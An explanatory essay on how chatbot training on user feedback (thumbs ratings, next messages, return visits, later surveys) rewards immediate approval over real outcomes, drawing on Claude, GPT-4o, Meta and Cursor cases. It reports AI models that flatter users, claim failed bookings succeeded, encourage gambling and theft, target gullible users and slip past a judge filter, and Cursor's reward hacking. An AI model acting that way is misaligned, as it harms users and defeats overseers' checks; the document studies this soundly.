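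Suppose 2% of users give a thumbs up when the chatbot answers immediately. If it asks a question first, only 0.1% give the question a thumbs up, but 3% give one to the better answer that follows. Although asking leads to more thumbs up in total, a ratings model trained on individual replies will score the question a twentieth as high as an immediate answer, so a policy trained on that score will stop asking.

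The final thumbs up comes too late to reward the question that made the good answer possible. Giving earlier replies some credit for that rating would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help the tenant. She clicked before she knew whether the advice was right, just as the customer in the shopping experiment gave a judgement before knowing how the purchase had turned out.

Users tend to click at friendly endings. This habit led Meta's chatbot, which was trained on hearts, to say "bye" so often, and it affects the character chats too. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. They give no counts for either pattern, so it's hard to say how much of the thumbs data is affected.

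The thumbs-up model agrees closely with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences, but this is only partly reassuring. Annotators also judge a reply by reading it, unless someone pays them to check the facts, so the two models can agree while both fail to reflect what happens after the reply is read. Thumbs-up scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, even though live users engaged less with version 12.

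### Thumbs ratings on conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* more directly addresses whether users reward replies that may harm them. The study looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that strangers are spying on her, declare her partner "toxic", or write a message to an ex that she sends word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings matched human labels exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

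The researchers applied these ratings to more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely to get a thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't simply reflect higher ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones.

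The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say that they regretted it or that it hadn't sounded like them. The share of thumbs up was well below average in conversations with signs of distorted actions and in those with signs of distorted value judgements. But users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated the conversation more favourably than average.

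Users like the advice at first, rate it lower after seeing it go wrong, and stay satisfied if they never discover the mistake, as expected from the timing argument. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, for several reasons.

The drop in ratings comes partly from how the team found these cases. They searched for expressions of regret, among other signs, and people who say they regret following advice are less likely to have given it a thumbs up. The result for value judgements is weaker still, because the team couldn't find a confirmed example to check that classifier against.

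The higher ratings don't show that distortion caused the approval either. The study treats each rating as a judgment of the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and they are more likely to rate conversations that were notably helpful or bad.

Such later judgments also seldom appear in the log. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations, about 0.9% had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's actions, but only 0.018%, or roughly one in fifty of those, contained signs that this had happened. Some of the others did no harm, but a user who regrets sending a message has little reason to reopen the chat and say so. If she gave the draft a thumbs up, that rating stays in the training data.

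### Where clicks do track success

Users can check many answers before rating them. A programmer can run the code, and someone who asked for a shorter email can see whether it is shorter, so their clicks can reflect a result they have already seen. About 40% of the conversations in the random Claude sample involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion.

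How many users need to check before a false promise stops paying? Take the tenant's two possible replies again, and suppose that 70% of raters like the confident letter and 50% like the reply that asks them to look at the lease. If everyone who checks first and finds the letter wrong withholds the thumbs up, the letter's rate becomes

$$0.7 \times (1 - wv)$$

where w is the share of letters that are wrong and v is the share of raters who check before clicking. The letter loses its lead only if wv is greater than about 0.29. If 40% of the letters are wrong, more than 71% of raters have to check first. For code that fails as soon as someone runs it, that is plausible. For a lease in a drawer it isn't, and a confident answer gives the tenant less reason to go and look.

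A thumbs down often marks a real failure, as it did on BlenderBot 3, and training on it is useful. But users can only give a thumbs down to failures they notice, so this training removes the visible errors first. *Who's in Charge?* reports that potentially harmful conversations made up a growing share of Claude's rated conversations over the year, and suggests this may be because better models gave users fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about. If so, ratings become less useful for catching errors as models improve.

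Users may also sincerely want the chatbot to decide for them. The study doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors and other experts. In one of its invented test conversations, a tired user who hadn't eaten and had a report due at five asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both candidate replies told the user to eat first. One only gave instructions, while the other added that the user knew the situation best and asked which option seemed more doable. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies scored the instructions-only reply much higher, and it's hard to see why the user would be wrong to prefer it too. A provider that treated every such preference as a mistake would be replacing the user's judgement with its own.

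Across 360 invented conversations like this one, choosing the reply that the preference model scored highest, out of up to 32, barely changed how often Claude supported a distortion. So a broader reward doesn't necessarily share the tendency found in raw thumbs ratings, though this one didn't correct it. More specific training can reduce the tendency. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, trained partly on data about relationship guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving such guidance.

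Chatbots in general seem to tell people what they want to hear. Cheng (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating someone. This is consistent with training that rewards immediate approval, but it can't show that rating clicks are responsible. Companies also train models on paid raters' preferences and to imitate human writing, and either could have the same effect.

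### Sorting tasks by how soon success shows

The timing argument is stronger the longer it takes for success to become visible, provided that users can't judge the answer by reading it.

| Task | When the user learns whether it worked | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A joke, a bedtime story, casual company | While reading | Weak, because enjoying the reply is most of the purpose |
| Code to run, a text to shorten | Within minutes, often before clicking | Weak for visible errors, stronger for hidden bugs |
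| A product, a restaurant, a recipe | Hours to weeks later | Strong, and tested directly for products |
| A lease, a medical decision, a message to an ex | Days to years later | Strong in theory, with indirect evidence from Claude |
| Whether a suspicion is justified, who was right in a quarrel | Often never | Strong, and waiting may not help |

How well a click reflects task success depends on the user's knowledge as well as the task. A housing lawyer could spot the tenant's problem while reading, so her click would provide information that the tenant's can't. Providers could give more weight to ratings from people who can check the answer, but they would have to know who those people are, and many providers unlink ratings from accounts.

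Even a task in the first row can belong lower in the table, depending on what the user wants. Someone who chats with a character every evening may enjoy each conversation and still wish, a year later, that she had spent the time with friends. Her thumbs up measures success well if she only wanted company for the evening, but if she hoped to feel less lonely, it comes much too early to show whether the chats helped.

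For the middle rows, the direction of the incentive is well supported, but its size in a real chatbot is unknown. To measure it, a provider would have to run a live trial, training one model on immediate clicks and another on ratings that similar users gave after acting on the answers, then comparing how the users fared. Such a trial would be of little use for the last row, because people who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations that encouraged them and might give another thumbs up if asked again later.

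## Signals that arrive after the user has acted

After a user rates a reply, a provider can also look at what she writes next, what she does with the reply, whether she comes back, and what she says if asked weeks later. A longer delay lets her learn more about the outcome but makes it harder to tell which reply caused it.

Some signals that users give without being asked arrive no later than a click on a rating button. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowdworkers as they read chatbot replies. With this data, a model could predict which of two replies a reader preferred with 64% accuracy, up from 55% with the text alone. Such data could help make up for the shortage of ratings, but it still measures what people think while reading a reply, before they act on it.

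### The next message

Suppose the tenant finds the notice clause in her lease and writes, "It says three months. Please fix the letter." The provider can now learn that the reply failed and what was wrong with it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such messages into five kinds. A user may rephrase the request, point out an error and correct it, point out an error without correcting it, ask for something that was missing, or express approval. One of the researchers read 223 conversations from a public collection and found 101 pieces of feedback, nine of them positive.

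The team then gave a language model the five definitions and had it quote each piece of feedback it found. The model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the researcher's. It missed 43 that the researcher had found, and more than half of its own finds were wrong or debatable. On the full collection it extracted 173,859 examples, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. The team's explanation is that users can get a better answer by correcting the model but not by thanking it. Thumbs ratings on Claude, by contrast, were mostly positive.

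The usual way to tie a message to a reply is to assume that it refers to the one just before it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trace it to individual tokens. Their model computes the probability of each token in a reply y twice, once from the conversation x alone and once with the user's next message o added. Token i then gets the score

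$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If a user asked for only a yes or no and complains about an extra sentence, the extra words should get negative scores, but the "yes" should not. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares replies. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 on a set of hard maths and coding prompts.

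A correction may apply only to the person who wrote it. If a model learned from the tenant to answer "three months" to everyone, it would mislead the next tenant. In a later study, Don-Yehiya's team used a model to check real feedback for this problem, and the model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to everyone asking the same question.

### Whether feedback improves the answer

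*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports discouraging results from follow-up messages. For replies that users had complained about, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one with the complaint provided and one without it. A reward model scored the answer informed by the complaint higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% when it didn't.

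They also fine-tuned models on these answers. On WildBench, a set of long and complex user requests, Mistral 7B scored 51.7 after training on the fresh answers and 31.8 after training on the informed ones. On MT-Bench, which has shorter questions, it scored higher with the informed answers (6.32 against 5.77). Praise was also a problem because, in one of the two collections they used, many of the prompts that led to it were attempts to get around the model's safety training, and users praised the model for complying.

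Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the automated judges are at fault. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant errors in them in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, which produced 2,000 flawed answers. Another model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with simulated feedback explaining the fix and once without. A grader that was given the fix checked whether the error was gone. The team repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

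| Faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model then judged the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For planted errors revised by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the revision made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge chose it just 55% of the time for planted errors and 34% for real complaints. Models were worse at judging repairs they couldn't have made without help, and the judge seemed to favour changes of style.

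The evidence from planted errors is strong, because the grader was told what to look for and agreed well with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so those figures are much less certain. The experiment also involved no training. Biased judging could explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model gave the informed answers low scores, but it's unclear whether it could explain a 20-point drop on WildBench.

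The same experiment suggests that a message that gives the fix can help a model much more than a thumbs down. In a smaller sample of planted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% without feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, and 80.8% when told the fix.

### Polite thanks and provocative replies

A user's thanks can be a poor sign of success even when the system recognizes them correctly. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models serve simulated customers by day and trained them each night on conversations in which a separate model classified the customer's reaction as happy. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the language models for bookings they had got wrong. Only 20% of the conversations chosen for training had succeeded.

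After 30 days, the larger model's success on airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%. Copies trained on verified successes ended at 35%. Each kind of training had only three runs, but all three pairs showed a large gap on these tasks.

In a separate shopping test, the simulated users did know the outcome, but some were polite about failure. One version of the reaction reader classified "thank you so much for trying" as approval, and three of the five models trained with it stopped buying anything. Kongsilp's next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%, but recognized fewer genuine acceptances.

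A provider can avoid interpreting messages by using simpler signals, such as whether the user writes back. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several on 3.1 million logged BlenderBot replies. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it, then had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies and kept the one the classifier scored highest.

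| Signal used to choose replies | Wins minus losses against the original chatbot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user writes back | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

A chatbot can get people to write back by provoking them. Using the joy signal avoided this, but the share of insincere replies rose slightly, from 20% to 22.5%. These differences are uncertain. If each percentage comes from 200 replies, as the half-point increments suggest, even the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% narrowly misses statistical significance.

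### Accepted suggestions, kept edits and completed bookings

Records of use show what the user did with an answer. The clearest production reports come from Cursor, whose coding tool suggests a programmer's next change and inserts it if she presses the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains on these decisions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

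$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the gain was fewer unwanted interruptions.

Each acceptance belongs to one suggestion, so credit assignment is easy. But the programmer decides within seconds, often before running the code, and a model could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only short, obvious changes. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. Developers must decide what counts as a rejection, too. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, RLinf's open reproduction, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, which could penalize long suggestions that take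 time to read.

For its coding agent Composer, Cursor also tracks whether edits stay in the code. Jackson and colleagues say that feedback on Composer currently arrives within an hour. They expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will be judging a finished result. However, an edit that stays may still contain an unnoticed bug. Composer's habit of putting off risky edits shows that a model can also avoid negative feedback by doing less.

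If the user rewrites an answer, the log contains two versions for the same prompt, which a thumbs rating doesn't provide. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to learn from such logs. The simplest method is to fine-tune on the edited version, but engineers could also train on both versions, with the edited one marked as preferred. Some edits will reflect only one person's taste.

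Tests give a more objective record of whether code works. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working software, had the model rebuild them, and rewarded it if the new code passed the tests. The company reports that creating such tasks on a large scale also led to unexpected reward hacking.

For shopping and travel, the obvious record is a completed purchase or booking, but a model can complete more of them without choosing better ones. In Kongsilp's shopping test, models trained on verified good purchases went from buying something on 19% of tasks to 99%. The average quality of a purchase barely changed, from 67 out of 100 before training to 63 after.

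A reward for completed choices can also discourage a chatbot from asking the user before it acts. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which simulates travel planning, 1,501 conversations in the main comparison earned no reward. Of these, 1,497 had left at least one choice open, and the other four had recorded two wrong options. One simulated traveller wanted a brief reason and a chance to respond before any irreversible choice. Respecting that wish often delayed a choice that the reward required.

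Training only on successes can also narrow the range of tasks a model does well. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, about three quarters of the verified successes came from airline tasks, which the models already handled best. The larger model's success rate on telecom tasks, which weren't included in this training, fell from 32% to 10%. Sampling successes evenly across kinds of task might reduce this effect, but Kongsilp didn't test it.

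### One return visit and forty replies

Suppose the tenant gets forty replies in her first week with a chatbot: one about her notice period, nine about recipes and thirty from a role-play character. If she returns the following week, it is unclear which replies should get the credit.

Engineers could label all forty replies as positive, but this turns one observation into forty examples. If they divide the credit equally, each reply gets 0.025, so the role-play gets 0.75 in total because it was the longest conversation. They could also favour recent replies by giving each one 0.9 times the credit of the next. The last reply would then get about 10% of the credit and the first about 0.2%.

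None of these rules measures what a reply contributed. If the tenant had a 60% chance of returning anyway and the answer about her lease raised it to 61%, the answer contributed one percentage point. The log can't show this because it doesn't record what she would have done after a different answer. An experiment could, by randomly giving different answers to people who ask about notice periods, but it would need about 37,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 61%.

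Return visits are therefore more practical for comparing whole versions of a model. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta predicts them. A classifier reads a conversation and a reply, and estimates whether the user will start another session within six hours of ending the current one. Each new version answers the same 4,832 prompts, and the team compares its average classifier score with the current version's.

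However, people also return to things that harm them. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to support well-being, describes a widely reported case in which a late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story. For days, the assistant encouraged a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. A classifier trained on six-hour returns would probably count many of those sessions as successes.

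Rewarding retention would encourage a chatbot to leave things unfinished or make users feel that they need it. The association between hearts and retention at Meta can't distinguish people who benefited from people who became dependent. It seems safer to treat a fall in return visits as a warning that something may be wrong than to reward every rise.

### Ratings requested later

A provider could instead ask the tenant a month later whether the notice period in her letter was right. This solves the credit-assignment problem, because the question is about a particular reply. Later ratings can also differ greatly from early ones, as Liang and colleagues found once their shoppers knew what they had bought. No chatbot provider appears to have published results from training on ratings requested days or weeks after a conversation. Simulated hindsight avoids the wait but depends on how well the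 simulator predicts the outcome.

Surveys have the same selection problem as clicks. If 80% of letters worked but tenants whose letters failed are three times as likely to answer, only 57% of answers will report success. The provider also has to keep the user linked to the reply for a month, which conflicts with the practice of unlinking feedback from accounts.

The model will also have changed by then. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, could release 144 versions in 30 days. A reward model can still learn from old replies and their outcomes, but newer models may make different mistakes. A policy could also avoid bad ratings by giving answers too vague to be wrong, so the survey should ask both whether the answer was correct and whether it helped.

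### Weighting clicks by how well they predict success

Clicks are quick and outcomes are informative, so it makes sense to use a small number of known outcomes to decide how much to trust the clicks:

1. Divide conversations into kinds of task and define success for each.
2. Draw a random sample of rated replies from each kind and find out what happened, for example by running the code or asking the user later.
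3. Compare the success rate of replies that got a thumbs up with that of replies that got a thumbs down.
4. Use these success rates as training labels, after subtracting the average for that kind of task.
5. Check the estimates on a fresh sample whenever the model changes.

Here is an invented example with 200 rated replies of each kind:

| | Coding | Tenancy |
|---|---|---|
| Success after a thumbs up | 135 of 150 (90%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
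| Success after a thumbs down | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Difference | 60 points | 10 points |
| Average success | 75% | 57.5% |
| Training label for a thumbs up | +0.15 | +0.025 |
| Training label for a thumbs down | −0.45 | −0.075 |

A click on a tenancy answer now counts a sixth as much as a click on a code answer. Subtracting the average in step 4 prevents the model from earning a higher reward just because a conversation is about code.

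The sample has to be large enough to show whether the clicks contain any information. The 95% interval for the tenancy difference runs from −6 to 26 points, so the tenancy clicks might contain none. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 2,000 replies with known outcomes. Until it has them, the team should give tenancy clicks little or no weight.

Giving thumbs ratings a smaller weight also can't correct them when users prefer the reply that works less well. If users like the confident letter more than the advice to check the lease, the ratings will favour the letter at any positive weight. Engineers would have to estimate success separately for replies that make a firm claim and replies that ask the user to check something. With data on enough outcomes, they could train a model to predict success directly, using the rating as one input.

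Nobody seems to have published this whole procedure for thumbs ratings and real task outcomes, but several teams have tested parts of it. *Who Drifted* (2026) calibrates a cheap language-model judge against a stronger one, separately for each quality being scored. When the cheap judge's score rose by one point, the stronger judge's rose by an average of 0.87 points for helpfulness and 0.60 for coherence, but by almost nothing for verbosity. The cheap judge's scores are therefore worth keeping for helpfulness but nearly useless for verbosity.

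*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) adds the check in step 5. The study compared five systems on 4,961 prompts, using a cheap judge for every reply and GPT-5 as the expensive standard. With GPT-5 labels for only 5% of the sample, the calibrated scores ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. The calibrated scores for a deliberately unhelpful system were too high by 0.31 on average, and a small sample of fresh labels exposed the error. But GPT-5 also judges an answer by reading it, so its labels can't replace the landlord's response to the tenant.

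Li and colleagues calibrated their predictions of return visits against real users' engagement in earlier A/B tests, then fixed the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Calibration reduced the number of comparisons in which the scores pointed in the wrong direction from 31 to zero. The scores agreed best with the experimental results when the two versions differed in capability, and more modestly when they were closely matched. However, Meta's target was engagement, and the team uses the scores to choose which versions to test on users, not to train the versions.

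A team adapting the method to task success would have to choose its outcome measure carefully. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) ranks a set of recommenders by each of three measures of success and compares these rankings with one based on users' reported satisfaction. The rank correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.78, depending on the measure.

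The weights may also have to differ between users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimates the effect of a health coach always using its software tools rather than never using them. For two of four types of user, the objective measure improved while satisfaction fell. For a third type both improved, and for the fourth both got worse. These estimates come from logs, not a trial, but they suggest that a single weight for all health questions could be wrong for many users.

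## Detecting harm from training on ratings before release

Providers usually learn about real outcomes too late to use them in deciding whether to release a new model, so they rely on tests that take days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had looked good on nearly all of these tests and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

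OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch the previous May. For each one, engineers tried many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a single model and put it through four kinds of review:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, covering areas such as maths, coding and personality.
- "Vibe checks", in which experienced staff chat with the model to see whether anything feels wrong.
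- Safety tests, which can block a launch but mostly concern harm by malicious users.
- A small A/B test.

The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. It added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI may already have been using these ratings in other ways, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which it published a few days later, describes thumbs feedback as part of how the company normally shapes its models' behaviour.

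The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the question. The company chose to trust the test results over the testers' impressions and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

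In OpenAI's early assessment, the thumbs reward and the other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift, and memory made the effects worse in some cases. OpenAI gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

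Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest reply leads a flattering one by 0.10 on the primary reward, and each of two changes favours the flattering reply by 0.06. The honest reply still wins by 0.04 with either change alone, but loses by 0.02 with both. Engineers who test the changes separately will therefore approve both.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update, known internally as HH, did best of a handful of candidates in A/B tests. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's account says that hands-on testing hadn't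 explicitly flagged sycophancy. Perhaps the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. In both accounts, people noticed a problem but couldn't stop the release.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If so, the reward added in April can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. A/B tests also can't reveal flattery that the new and current versions share, because they only compare one version with the other.

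### An A/B test that counted the same clicks

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs up and thumbs down, which of two side-by-side replies users preferred, and patterns of use. Because OpenAI trained the April update with a reward based on thumbs ratings, the share of thumbs up was no longer an independent check on the update.

Suppose that, without a thumbs reward, 80% of good updates and 20% of bad ones raise the share of thumbs up. A rise is then four times as likely after a good update as after a bad one, so it's useful evidence that an update is good. Now suppose training on thumbs increases these figures to 95% and 90%. A rise is then almost as likely after a bad update as after a good one, so it hardly helps distinguish them.

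Flattery can also raise the other two metrics, even though they weren't copies of the reward. Side-by-side preferences are also immediate judgements, and people may come back to a chatbot that flatters them. All three metrics could therefore improve because of flattery, and their agreement would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured the users' approval more precisely.

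### OpenAI's changes since the rollback

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase to let interested users try some models early. Volunteers can report things that a thumbs rating leaves out, but they may be more enthusiastic than ordinary users and slower to notice that a chatbot has become too agreeable.

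By August 2025, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, according to its post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It didn't explain the change, so it's unclear whether thumbs ratings remained a direct reward. OpenAI also said in the post that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That metric wouldn't have stopped the April update, which did well on daily return.

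To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

These are large improvements, and the agreement between results on live traffic and fixed prompts is reassuring. But if a similar grader supplied both the reward and the test results, the evaluation could again be circular, because GPT-5 may partly have learned to flatter in ways that the grader misses. Human judges who had no part in the training could check this on a sample of replies. OpenAI also still used user preferences in GPT-5, training the router that chooses between its models on which replies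 users preferred, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added sets of test prompts, including one on emotional reliance.

### Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot

Nie and colleagues had a warning before users saw version 12 of Meta's social chatbot. Their two reward models produced conflicting win rates for it, 70.7% on user traffic and 43.7% on internal conversations. In the A/B test, activity per active user fell, and the number of daily active users rose by only about 0.05%. Version 11 had raised activity per active user by 18.2% and the number of active users by about 4.5%.

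Version 12 shows what can happen when a team optimizes too hard for any learned reward. It isn't direct evidence about thumbs ratings, because both reward models were trained on annotators' preferences.

A reward model used in training tends to overrate the model it helped train, even when nothing has gone wrong. Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while reward models scored the new version higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time.

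After version 12, the team adopted a 65% ceiling on win rates, which limits each update but not the total change across updates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the team's target win rate of 60% means that the new version scores 0.41 higher on the log-odds scale. If eight successive updates each gained that much, the last version would beat the original 96% of the time, even though each update stayed below the ceiling. Meta retrains its reward models along the way, so the gains may not add up exactly like this. But a team can easily check for cumulative change by including a version from a year ago in each comparison. This would also help catch the kind of sycophancy that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe in both the March and April versions of ChatGPT.

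Version 12 also used many more emojis than most other versions, but such habits don't always come from the reward model. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team therefore counts emojis, stock phrases and similar features in the model's replies after each stage of training.

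Meta's A/B test detected the failure because it measured how much people used the chatbot, which the reward model had predicted badly. A chatbot that kept people talking by flattering them would probably have passed the test.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how much harm training on user ratings can do when some users reward bad responses. They started with Llama 3 8B, an open model that had already had safety training, and placed it in four simulated settings.

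| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to drink, gamble or steal, and likes encouragement | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, table or room, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, discourage the booking or keep asking for details |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the risks, so that more users try it |
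| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model on both with KTO. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

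Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering stealing medicine from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan.

In the booking setting, the user would be unhappy to hear about an error but could not see it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. This is the simplest form of the timing problem, because the user rates the model before she arrives at the hotel.

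### Targeting 2% of users

Not everyone wants a therapist to encourage an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a majority of users who rewarded sensible advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement. The model received background information describing this minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

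This small group can have a large influence because training uses only the conversations with the most extreme ratings. If all their conversations get the highest ratings, 2% of users can supply up to 32% of the top sixteenth. A minority could be similarly overrepresented in a real log if its members click more often. If 2% of users each leave ten times as many thumbs up as other users do, they contribute 17% of the total.

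The model could single out gullible users without a label identifying them. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to behave harmfully towards people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behaviour and in 20% with the others.

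An average over all users can easily hide such behaviour. If the model harms 2% of users, its average rating still goes up, and a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If she sees one or two, she may take them for isolated mistakes.

### Safety data and a judge model

The team tried two safeguards. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's results on standard tests, so it could make a harmful model look safer.

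This is probably because the two kinds of data rarely conflict. A model can learn to refuse the dangerous requests in a safety dataset and still encourage a particular kind of user to gamble, if nothing in the safety data resembles those conversations.

For the second safeguard, the team used GPT-4o mini to judge the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. In a fourth variant, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly the best.

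In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by questioning whether the trip was a good idea. The judge used for filtering could see the failed tool calls and was instructed to treat hiding an error as deceptive. It still let many of these conversations through, because a remark about the weather in New York, for example, looks innocent on its own.

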